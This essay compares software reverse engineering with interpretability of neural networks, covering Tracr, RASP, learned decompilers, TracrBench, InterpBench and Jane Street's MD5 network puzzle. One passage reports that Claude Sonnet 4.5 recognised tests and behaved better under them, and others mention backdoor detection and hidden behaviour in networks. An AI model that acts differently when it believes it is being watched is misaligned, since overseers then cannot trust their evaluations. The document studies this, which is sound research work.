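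Yona's other main example is a copy of Photoshop that rejects a wrong serial number with a pop-up. He would set a breakpoint, an instruction to pause, everywhere the program can open a pop-up, then enter a wrong number and see where the program paused. From there he would follow the call stack, the list of functions waiting for the current one to finish, back to the code that checked the number. He thinks beginners lose time following every register, while experts guess at a high level and look closely only where it matters.

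Florian Magin, who had worked in reverse engineering for about seven years, replied that this account leaves out the tools. He said an expert can skip most of a binary only because IDA or Ghidra has already analysed all of it, which can take hours if the binary is large, and that people have spent decades building those tools. The results for language models fit his argument, since every system that worked from a traditional decompiler's output beat every system that worked from assembly.

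Magin also suggested that the later stages of a decompiler should be more useful for networks than the earlier ones. The earlier stages produce a graph of operations and the values that pass between them. They would help little, because a network is already more or less such a graph. The later stages find patterns in the graph and replace them with larger named pieces. For example, a decompiler might recognize a group of optimized instructions as the standard routine for copying text. Magin expected such patterns to be harder to find in networks, because compilers often keep one copy of a function and call it from many places, and a network may not.

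### What carries over to networks

The table compares some standard methods with their closest counterparts for networks.

| Method in software | Counterpart in a network | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis: reading code without running it | Reading the weights | Partly. A weight means little until one knows what the activations on either side represent. |
| Breakpoints: pausing to inspect memory | Recording activations at a chosen layer | Yes, and it is easier. But in a standard network every layer runs on every input, so seeing that one ran reveals nothing. |
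| Call stacks: finding what led to this point | Tracing an output back to the parts that contributed to it | Weakly. Instead of a short list of callers, one gets many contributions of different sizes. |
| Library signatures: labelling known functions automatically | Searching for known circuits, such as curve detectors | Partly. Training produces variants, not exact copies. |
| Type recovery | Working out what a direction represents | The aim carries over, but most of the clues do not. |
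| Symbolic execution: treating inputs as unknowns and working out which conditions lead where | Working out which inputs switch each ReLU neuron on or off | In small networks. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases. |
| Differential testing: comparing two implementations on the same inputs | Comparing a network with a recovered program | Yes, with the same weakness: it covers only the inputs tried. |

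Some methods carry over badly because they depend on facts about software that aren't true of networks. But a network's architecture defines every operation as exactly as a processor's manual defines every instruction, so nobody has to guess what a step does in either.

Calling conventions have no equivalent in a transformer. The decompiler knew which register held the first argument because compilers follow a shared convention. An attention head can write its result to the residual stream in any direction found during training, and a later layer can read it from there. The input tokens and output scores have fixed meanings, but the values in between do not. Yona saw this as a big difference between the fields. Software has standard formats for images and text, which he can usually look up, whereas finding a network's representations takes a lot of work.

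Programs also share library code, and a tool that has a record of a library function can label it in other programs that contain it. Some features, such as curve detectors, recur across networks, but their weights are not copied from a standard version.

Software also has human authors, and the assumption of sensible design that Dennett described helps people catch their tools' mistakes. A participant in the study by Votipka and colleagues sometimes saw the decompiler produce what looked like an infinite loop. He blamed the decompiler, because in programming "no one does anything all that odd". Someone who finds an odd structure in a trained network can't tell in this way whether the method or the network is odd. (A network built by hand, such as one that computes the MD5 hash, is an exception.)

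Networks also have the advantage of being easier to run and change than some programs. A participant who was studying software from a cheap camera only read it because emulating the camera's hardware would have taken too long, and malware often checks whether it is running in a debugger. Anyone who has a network's weights and enough computing power can run it, record every activation and change any of them. Overwriting a random value in a running program may well crash it, but a network will still produce an output to compare with the original.

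Networks also have gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given internal value changed slightly. Software has no general equivalent, because changing one bit of a program may do nothing or break everything. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, can produce the gradients for all the activations. But gradients describe only small changes. In the six-weight network that computes the gap between x and y, the gradient at x = 7 and y = 3 correctly predicts that raising y slightly lowers the output, but raising y to 12 increases the output from 4 to 5.

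### Aiming for less than the whole program

Yona told Nanda that reverse engineers are often looking for one vulnerability or one function. Nanda had assumed that they try to turn a whole binary back into source code, but Yona said this is rarely the goal and usually a waste of time.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since changed direction too. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, reported that Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models fully. At the start of December, the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which drops complete reverse engineering as the main goal. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a measurable proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first.

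One reason is the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into separate features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved the scores for how accurately they rebuilt the original activations, but felt it learned little from doing so. The errors showed no sign of going away, and simpler tools often did as well or better on practical tasks, though sparse autoencoders remained good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team also lists superposition and "self-repair", in which other parts of a network make up for one that researchers have disabled. Self-repair weakens one of the advantages described above, because an intervention may show no effect even when the part matters. Models also now work through long chains of text and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace to a single circuit.

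Their main positive example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour its developers would not want), the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. In the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result. The team acknowledges that the subtracted activations might have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would make the 8% misleading, but does not think they did.

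One reader objected that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their work would be useful. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. A long-time critic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the post but thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several". It would judge that work by what people can do with the results, which also allows the opposite approach of understanding very small models completely. When asked whether it is just giving up, the team answers that, strictly speaking, it may be giving up on complete reverse engineering.

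Yona's experience supports them only up to a point. He can ignore most of a binary because, with a decompiler's help, he could read almost any part of it if he had to. Researchers can't yet do that with the parts of a language model they leave unexplained. This matters little if they want to change one behaviour, but a good deal if they want to show that a model contains no hidden deception, which Nanda says was one of the original hopes for reverse-engineering a whole model.

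## Testing the tools on programs compiled into weights

Developers of decompilers can check their work by compiling a program whose source they have, running the decompiler on the binary and comparing its output with the source. Interpretability researchers usually can't do this, because nobody knows which program a trained network runs. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can try a method on a network they already understand.

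### A programming language for transformers

Tracr compiles programs in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. RASP has two types of variable: sequences as long as the input, and grids called selectors, which compare positions with each other. Two sequences are built in: `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` numbers its positions from 0. Programmers make new variables with a few operations:

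- Elementwise operations work on each position separately. For example, `indices + 1` adds 1 to every position number.
- `select` compares every position with every other and produces a selector, a grid of ones and zeros that specifies the positions that each position will draw on.
- `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence, and averages the selected values for each position to make a new sequence.

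RASP's operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. MLP layers perform the elementwise operations. An attention head performs a `select` when it computes which tokens to copy from and an `aggregate` when it copies. RASP also has a transformer's limits. A program can't contain a loop that runs longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", counting the current one:

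```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line produces this grid, with a row for each position that is looking and a column for each position it can look at:

```
      x  a  c  x
x     1  0  0  0
a     1  1  0  0
c     1  1  1  0
x     1  1  1  1
```

The third line averages `is_x` over the ones in each row. The results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

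### Compiling it by hand

Tracr first converts the program into a graph and works out which values each sequence can contain. It then reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each sequence. A grid such as `prevs` needs no space in the stream because it becomes part of an attention head. A number takes one dimension, while a category, such as a token, takes one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the actual value and 0 in the others. If the possible tokens are a, b, c and x, the example needs 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, including one that is always 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

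The first line of the program is elementwise, so it becomes part of an MLP layer. A single neuron is enough:

```
is_x = ReLU(1 * tokens:x)
```

Here `tokens:x` is the dimension that holds a 1 when the token is "x". The neuron's other input weights are all zero. For more complicated functions, Tracr builds a lookup table out of neurons, or approximates the function with straight line segments if the values are numbers.

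The other two lines become one attention head. The head scores every pair of positions and then applies softmax, a function that raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, giving shares that add up to 1. Tracr sets the weights so that the scores are the grid above multiplied by 100. Equal scores get equal shares, and a position with a score of 0 gets about *e*<sup>−100</sup> times the share of a position with a score of 100, which is practically nothing. The second token therefore splits its attention equally between the "x" before it and itself. The head then reads `is_x` and writes the average to `frac_prevs`, using a single non-zero weight in a 14-by-14 grid.

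A row of a RASP grid can be all zeros, but a head's attention shares must add up to 1, so the head can't attend to nothing. Tracr solves this by adding an extra token with a score of 50 to the start of every input. This token gets nearly all the attention unless another token qualifies, in which case it gets almost none.

Finally, Tracr places the parts in layers. The head needs `is_x`, so the MLP layer has to come first. But Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer and end with an MLP layer, so the compiled network has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing. On "x a c x", the important dimensions contain these values:

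| Dimension | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second attention layer |

Attention can only average, so Tracr has to count indirectly. RASP has an operation, `selector_width`, that counts the ones in each row of a grid. To compile it, Tracr makes the head attend to the extra token as well and read a value that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If the head selects w ordinary tokens, the result is 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer computes w from this. A sorting program uses `selector_width` to count how many numbers in a list are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted order. A second attention layer then moves each number to its place.

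Tracr doesn't support everything in RASP. Suppose a head should attend to positions that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so softmax gives all the attention to the positions that meet both. A head meant to compute "or" then computes "and" whenever some position meets both. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, no other choice of weights fixes this in a single head if the variables have separate dimensions. Tracr therefore leaves out such combinations, and programmers have to rewrite the program, which usually requires more dimensions. Lindner and colleagues still compiled a program for every task that Weiss and colleagues had described.

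*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) offers an alternative to Tracr, compiling a different language, PSL, into a transformer whose attention picks out discrete positions. Giannou and colleagues proposed a design in 2023 that could in principle run any program by passing its output back through the same layers, but Lindner and colleagues describe the work as purely theoretical.

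### Making the variables share space

A compiled network has no superposition, because each variable in the program has its own dimensions. To see what happens when variables share dimensions, Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks. They kept all the compiled weights and trained one additional matrix, which packs what each layer writes into a smaller residual stream and unpacks it when a layer reads. They trained the matrix to make the compressed network match both the original's output and its activations at every layer.

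The example program ran essentially as well in 6 dimensions as in 14, but got worse with fewer than 6. Lindner and colleagues then looked at an 8-dimensional version. Since they knew what all 14 original dimensions meant, they could see what had happened to each. The three that matter most, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly stayed separate. The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c disappeared, since the program never needs to tell them apart. The dimensions for position overlapped, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time.

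This is superposition much as *Toy Models of Superposition* described it. The network drops features it doesn't need and overlaps the less important ones. But that paper used very simple networks, while here the variables depended on each other. `is_x` and `tokens:x` carry nearly the same information, and the compressed network stored them partly in the same place. A researcher who assumed that every direction stands for a separate feature could easily misread this overlap.

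After compression, the sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but its activations no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two networks' layers, which is 1 when activations point in the same direction, stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled network uses one dimension for each possible position, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number.

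The change occurred even though the training penalized every departure from the original activations, and accuracy alone would not have revealed it. Lindner and colleagues admit that this makes compressed networks less useful as test cases, because the source code no longer describes exactly what the network does. They also see it as a chance to learn which encodings networks tend to learn, although two small programs provide little evidence about that.

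### Running the compiler backwards

A compiler can produce as many pairs of programs and weights as needed, so researchers can train a network to translate the weights back into programs. Since Tracr follows fixed rules, one could also write a decompiler by hand, but Baker (2023) points out in *Inverse Tracr* that it would be of little use on other networks. Baker instead trained a meta-model, a network that takes another network's weights as input, hoping it would generalize better.

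In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their generator starts with the variables `tokens` and `indices`, then repeatedly applies a random operation to existing variables and saves the result as a new one. They discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or quickly. Their decompiler has the same general design as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but it converts weight matrices to RASP code instead of speech to text.

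The researchers tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it predicted each piece of the program given the correct version of all the preceding pieces. In the other, it had to rely on its own earlier predictions, as it would with an unknown network.

| Decompiled program | Sees the correct program so far | Sees its own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
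| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Behaves the same as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's two headline figures, over 30% exact and over 70% equivalent, therefore come from different tests. The decompiler did better without seeing the correct answer, and Thurnherr and Riesen suggest this is because it could build on its own earlier decisions. For example, a program can define two variables in either order if they don't depend on each other. When the decompiler is shown the correct answer and would have chosen the other order, it has to continue a program it didn't plan.

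Some of the equivalent programs differ from the original in sensible ways. In one, the decompiler replaced `abs(x)` with a function that returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The two functions differ only when x is negative, and here x was a count, so it never was. But random programs often do the same thing. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, so producing an equivalent program is probably easier here than it would be for programs people wrote for a purpose.

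Baker's meta-model got up to 73% of program tokens right on compiled weights, which is a much weaker result than getting 73% of whole programs right. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, a 20-token program would be entirely correct only about once in 500 attempts.

Both decompilers read compiled weights, which are far tidier than trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zero, and each variable lies along its own axis, so a pattern such as the triangle of ones in the example is easy to see. Training leaves few weights at exactly zero and can spread a variable over many neurons. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, which would rule it out for a large language model. They report that even when it succeeds, a person may need several minutes to work out what a dozen lines of RASP do.

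Baker planned to work up to trained networks in stages. He extended Lindner and colleagues' compression to a large set of programs, then trained new networks from random weights to copy the output of every block in a compiled network. Gradient descent set all the weights in these copies, but they are still more constrained than ordinary networks, whose training doesn't specify what each block should output.

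### Reading weights that training has set

Other meta-models take ordinary trained networks as input, but perform much simpler tasks. Langosco and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, trained one on about 4,000 small image classifiers. Some of these had a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a secret pattern in the image. The meta-model was over 99% accurate at detecting from the weights whether a new classifier had a backdoor when the pattern was of a kind included in its training data. It had only some success with other kinds.

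In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) looked more closely at what happens when the target networks change. He took an object-recognition network, reset about a third of its weights and retrained it to detect one of 1,000 image classes. He did this 60,000 times and trained a meta-model to identify the class from the new weights. Its first guess was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. To reach this accuracy, he had to train it on many copies of each network with the neurons in different orders, because reordering neurons along with their weights changes the order in which the weights are listed but not the network's behaviour.

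Then he retrained a few networks to pick out two classes instead of one. If the meta-model could tell from the weights what a network does, it should have put those two classes at the top of its list. Both were in its top two only 1.4% of the time, and in its top ten only 8.1% of the time. In another test, he shuffled neurons without moving all their weights to match, which should destroy the network's behaviour but leaves the overall statistics of the weights mostly unchanged. The meta-model's accuracy dropped but stayed well above chance, so it had been relying partly on those statistics.

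The change in Atkinson's test was small compared with the change from Tracr's output to a language model, so nobody should expect a decompiler trained on compiled weights to work on a language model. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to *extracting readable programs* from trained transformers. It rewrites the network itself as a RASP program and then simplifies that program.

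### Benchmarks with known programs

Compiled networks might still be useful for catching methods that don't work, but this takes many realistic programs, and RASP is awkward to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 RASP programs for tasks such as marking whether each position in a list is even or odd. Thurnherr and Scheurer first asked GPT-4 to write the programs. Each one had to compile and give the right answers on 1,000 inputs, both as RASP and as a transformer. GPT-4 succeeded on 49, and they wrote the rest by hand. They later tested GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of the time, on 101 of the tasks. With five attempts at each, it solved 57 in RASP, though it solved 96% in Python. They expected newer models to do better.

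The TracrBench paper argues that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, but that a method that works on compiled transformers may not work on trained ones. Researchers should therefore use TracrBench to test methods, not to develop them, because a method tuned on compiled weights may come to rely on their tidiness. Lindner and colleagues likewise call such tests "a minimum bar", but they add that a useful method might conceivably fail them if it depends on something that real networks have and compiled ones lack.

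*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the problem by training networks to follow known programs. Weiss and colleagues had already trained a transformer to match a RASP program's attention patterns as well as its answers. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy and its attention resembled the program's, but this doesn't prove that the rest of the network follows the program.

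Gupta and colleagues instead train a new network using interventions. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. During training, they run the network on one input but replace one part's activations with those from another input, and they make the matching replacement to that part's variable in the program. They train the network to give the same answer as the program after these replacements.

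For example, suppose the fraction-of-x program's main input is "x a c x" and the second input is "a x x a". Replacing `is_x` with its value on the second input changes it from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 0, and the program's output becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. If the network stores `is_x` in the assigned MLP layer, replacing that layer's activations with those from the second input should change the network's output in the same way. A network that computed the right answer differently would fail this test.

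This method, called interchange intervention training, never intervenes on parts of the network that have no assigned step, so an unassigned head can do some of the computation unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened in practice. Their stricter version also swaps the activations of unassigned parts and penalizes the network if its answer changes. They kept training until the networks passed both kinds of test every time on a separate set of inputs.

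InterpBench contains 86 such networks. All but one follow Tracr programs, 59 of them from TracrBench. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. That circuit works out who receives something in a sentence about two people. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, so a method has spare heads to rule out. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, and very differently from Tracr's. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs for its own experiments and describes TracrBench and InterpBench as the benchmarks for RASP.

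The known program may not fully describe these networks. When Gupta and colleagues replaced an unassigned part's activations with their average, the output stayed the same, as it should, but setting the activations to zero sometimes changed it. They say this may mean that the intended circuits are not entirely accurate, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test. The change could also have a harmless cause, since the training allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant, which is lost when the part is set to zero.

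### Comparing methods for finding circuits

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. Each method scores the connections between heads and MLP layers by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The researchers measured how often each method scored a connection in the true circuit higher than one outside it.

| Method | How it chooses | Result against ACDC |
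|---|---|---|
| ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) | Intervenes on connections and keeps those that affect the output | – |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points | No significant difference |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Learns by gradient descent which connections to switch off | Worse |
| Subnetwork probing | Does the same for whole heads and MLP layers | Worse |
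| Edge attribution patching | Estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient | Worse |

An earlier comparison, which used a few tasks and mostly circuits that people had found by hand, did not show whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. Here ACDC did clearly better, with a p-value of about 0.0004, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the two methods were equally good. But on one network it did worse than every method except plain edge attribution patching, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

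The paper's conclusion that integrated gradients are "as good as ACDC" on these tasks goes further than the evidence. With only 16 networks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching rely on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every test. ACDC intervenes directly, so small gradients don't affect it. Lindner and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, in which a method fails on an artificial network because it lacks something that ordinary networks have.

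It also weakens the claim that a method which can't find the right circuit in InterpBench won't give faithful results on the largest language models. The claim is plausible for a method that fails because it confuses useful parts with useless ones, but less so for one that fails because the gradients are tiny. Finding the right circuit in InterpBench doesn't guarantee faithful results on a language model either, since each InterpBench network does one small task and a language model does a great many at once. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because networks that do so little have too few features for the results to mean much.

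## Recovering a hand-built program from its weights

The networks in benchmarks such as InterpBench come with their programs. In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a network without its program, as a puzzle. The puzzle page supplied all the weights and suggested starting with the last two layers. Jane Street later described how one solver, a university student named Alex, worked it out, including his wrong turns. The account covers every step from raw weights to a working answer, though one success can't show how often his methods would fail.

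The network takes a short text and outputs a number. It output 0 for the sample input, "vegetable dog", and for almost everything else.

### Reading the last two layers

Alex plotted some of the weights and saw that they were all whole numbers. Training adjusts weights by tiny fractions, so somebody must have set these by hand, which meant there was a program to find. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent analysis, counted 2,721 layers of weights.

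The last layer has 48 inputs in three groups of 16, with weights of 1, −2 and 1 for the three groups and a bias of −15. The layer before it contains the same weights three times, with biases that rise by 1 from each group to the next. Together, the two layers take 16 bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and compute this for each byte v:

```
ReLU(v - x - 1) - 2*ReLU(v - x) + ReLU(v - x + 1)
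```

Here x is a fixed number stored in the biases, with a different x for each of the 16 bytes.

| Value of v | First term | Second term | Third term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| x + 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Below x all three terms are zero, and above x they cancel out, so the total is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. This works only for whole numbers. If v were halfway between x and x + 1, the total would be ½.

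The last layer adds up the 16 totals and subtracts 15. If all 16 bytes match, the result is 1. If 15 match, it is 0, and with fewer matches it is negative, which a final ReLU turns into 0. (The independent analysis leaves out the final ReLU, so it gives −15 for inputs such as "hello world", where no byte matches.)

As Jane Street intended, gradients don't help in finding an input that produces a 1. They would normally show which way to change the input, but if several bytes are wrong, a small change to any of them leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero.

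### Shrinking the network

Alex still had to find out how the other 2,719 layers turned a text into 16 bytes. He spent hours tracing connections without finding a part he could understand, so he converted the layers into equations and used a solver to look for an input that satisfied them all. ReLU complicates this because it treats positive and negative numbers differently. Alex added a variable for each ReLU to record which case applied, making the problem an integer linear program. The solver ran for a long time without finishing.

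He then looked for ways to make the problem smaller. In about 1,500 layers, some 80% of the neurons did nothing except copy a number from the previous layer. (In a plain stack of layers, a number can reach a distant layer only if every layer in between passes it on.) Alex applied a few simplifications over and over:

- If a neuron has a single input with a weight of 1, it is a copy, so he merged it with its source.
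- If all of a neuron's input weights are positive, its ReLU never has a negative number to remove, so he connected its inputs directly to the next layer.
- If two neurons in a layer have identical inputs, he merged them.

This cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The merges were safe because every weight and input was a whole number. In a trained network, a neuron that roughly copies another might have a weight of 0.98 and some small connections elsewhere, and the errors from merging thousands of such neurons could add up to a large one.

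The solver still didn't finish. Alex worked forward through the layers, calculating the largest value each neuron could reach, and found that many neurons could only be 0 or 1. That made it practical to use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula had 200,000 variables, one for each possible value of each neuron. After a day the SAT solver had reduced these to 20,000, but it got no further.

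### Recognizing the algorithm

Alex then considered what a person would have built. The puzzle needed a solution, and a SAT solver could probably have handled a network of random weights, so he guessed that the designers had chosen a function that is hard to run backwards. The best-known examples are hash functions, which turn text of any length into a number of fixed size. When he plotted the layer widths, he saw a 48-layer pattern repeated 32 times. He asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and concluded that nearly all of them do.

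This clue was weaker than it sounds, because the function turned out to be MD5. *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) specifies 64 steps, not 32. Thirty-two repeats of 48 layers also account for only 1,536 of the 2,721 layers, and Jane Street doesn't explain the mismatch. Other features fit MD5 better. Its 128-bit output matches the 16 bytes that the last two layers check. The network also accepts at most 55 characters, the longest text that fits into one of MD5's 512-bit blocks along with the padding and length that MD5 adds.

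MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, and updates one of them at every step:

```
a = b + ((a + F(b, c, d) + X[k] + T[i]) <<< s)
```

X[k] is one of 16 pieces of the padded text, T[i] is a constant, and `<<< s` rotates the bits by s places. F mixes the bits of the other three numbers, in a different way in each of the four rounds of 16 steps. A programmer can write this in a few dozen lines of C, but the network version is far larger. The additions alone required a circuit about 20 layers deep, because a carry from the lowest bit can affect every bit above it.

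To test his guess, Alex entered a text, computed its hash with separate programs for several common functions, and compared the results with the values in the second-to-last layer. MD5 matched and the others did not. An unrelated 128-bit hash would agree by chance about once in 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, so even one match is strong evidence for texts like the one he tried. The whole network seemed to come down to one line:

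```
return 1 if md5(text) == target else 0
```

### Where the network was not MD5

However, the network produced the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex thought this flaw might make it possible to reverse the hash and spent two days tracking it down.

He had Google's Gemini model write MD5 as an ordinary program and recorded the values of the program's variables as it ran. Then he searched each of the network's 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons held exactly the bits of a variable, and others held intermediate results. Once he had matched the neurons to the variables, he could follow a long text through both the program and the network and find where their values first differed.

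The error was in the first seven layers. MD5 adds the length of the text in bits, stored as a series of bytes with the lowest first. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, so the first four bytes should be 128, 1, 0 and 0, since 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network had 384, 0, 0 and 0. A byte in a computer's memory can't hold 384, but a neuron can. When later layers converted this number to binary, they produced seven ones and a lowest "bit" of 130, which add up to 384 if each is given its usual place value. (Jane Street also describes the bug as affecting lengths of 256 bits or more, which would include texts of exactly 32 characters.)

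Alex could now write a modified version of MD5 that reproduced the error, but it looked just as hard to reverse as the original. When he reported the bug, Jane Street told him it was an accident.

The program in the weights therefore differed from the MD5 its designers thought they had built for nearly half of the possible text lengths. Anyone who tested only short phrases or asked the designers would have called it MD5. If the aim is to recover what the network computes, the modified version is the right answer. Asking what a designer would have wanted led Alex to hash functions, but it also made him treat a mistake as a clue, so Dennett's warning about assuming good design applies even when there is a designer.

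### Knowing the program without being able to invert it

Alex could read the target hash from the biases and knew how the network computed hashes, but he still didn't know which text would produce a 1. Hash functions are meant to make such a text hard to find. *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (Zaikin, 2022) defines this property, called preimage resistance, as the infeasibility of finding any input that gives a chosen output. A single step of MD5 is easy to undo for someone who knows which piece of the text it used. But MD5 uses every piece once in each of its four rounds, so a guess at one piece has to work in all four steps that use it.

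Rivest conjectured that finding a text with a given MD5 hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup> operations. The best attack reported in *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) needs 2<sup>123.4</sup>, which at a trillion operations a second would take more than 400 quadrillion years. MD5 is known as broken because people can find two texts with the same hash in seconds, but they get to choose both texts, whereas Alex had to match a hash that someone else had chosen.

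This helps explain why Alex's SAT solver stalled. He had unknowingly asked it to invert all 64 steps of MD5. Researchers using SAT solvers had inverted a 28-step version in 2012, but didn't reach 29 steps until Zaikin (2024), *Inverting Step-Reduced SHA-1 and MD5 by Parameterized SAT Solvers*. Zaikin (2026), in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256 using parameterized SAT solver*, still calls inverting all 64 computationally infeasible.

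Alex eventually found the text by guessing. Jane Street had left hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, like "vegetable dog". A list of 10,000 words makes 100 million pairs, few enough for a computer to hash them all. Alex had earlier tried a list of that size, which was too small to contain the answer, but he succeeded with a bigger one. According to the independent analysis, the answer was "bitter lesson", after Rich Sutton's essay arguing that general methods with a lot of computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.

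The same analysis claims that the 2,719 earlier layers "were never needed" to find the answer. This is true only for someone who already knows that those layers compute MD5, and the analysis also began its search with phrases from Sutton's essay. Still, the final search needed only the target hash, the name of the algorithm and a good guess about the words. Much of Alex's effort went into work that the search didn't use, including the merged neurons and the traced bug.

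The one-line program with MD5 is about as short as Olah's `sum(inputs) > 50`, and it also gives the output for any short text. But it doesn't help a reader find the text that produces a 1, whereas the inputs that pass Olah's test are obvious from the code. So someone can understand a network completely and still not know what will trigger an unusual output, which designers of networks with hidden behaviour can exploit.

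### What a trained network would offer instead

Alex relied heavily on the network's regular structure. Its repeating layers suggested a hash function, and its whole-number weights let him merge neurons and match them to variables exactly. Training does not favor either feature, although it does produce some other regularities.

Jane Street's next puzzle was a trained network of 48 blocks, taken apart and shuffled. Each block multiplies its input by one grid of weights, applies ReLU, multiplies the result by a second grid, and adds this to the original input. Solvers had to pair up the grids and order the blocks, with about 10<sup>122</sup> possible arrangements. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, trained a network with the same architecture and noticed that multiplying a block's two grids gave mostly negative numbers along the diagonal. He proves that their sum must be negative if,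 among other assumptions, the blocks on average neither amplify nor shrink small changes in their input. When he scored all possible pairs for this pattern, every correct pair scored at least 1.76 and every wrong one less than 0.6. He then ordered the blocks by the size of their output weights and swapped neighbours whenever this brought the predictions closer to the original network's on 10,000 examples, until the error reached zero after 72 swaps.

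Park rebuilt the network exactly, but he couldn't tell what its 48 inputs measured, and he suspects the data may be synthetic. The pattern he used came from the training process, so his own network had it as well. It showed which parts belonged together but not what they did. The repetition in the MD5 network was more informative because it came from the algorithm.

Alex also had a library of known algorithms to compare against. He didn't have to work out MD5 from the weights, because Rivest had published it decades earlier and anyone could run a copy. When researchers found the Fourier method for modular addition in a small transformer, no similar library included it. A trained network's algorithm can be easier to identify if someone chose a simple rule for it to learn. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes two such networks, which the researcher Stephen Casper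 set as puzzles. Solvers had to infer the function he had used to label the training data. They succeeded with both, but they knew from the start that such a function existed. No single labelling function produces the text that a language model learns from.

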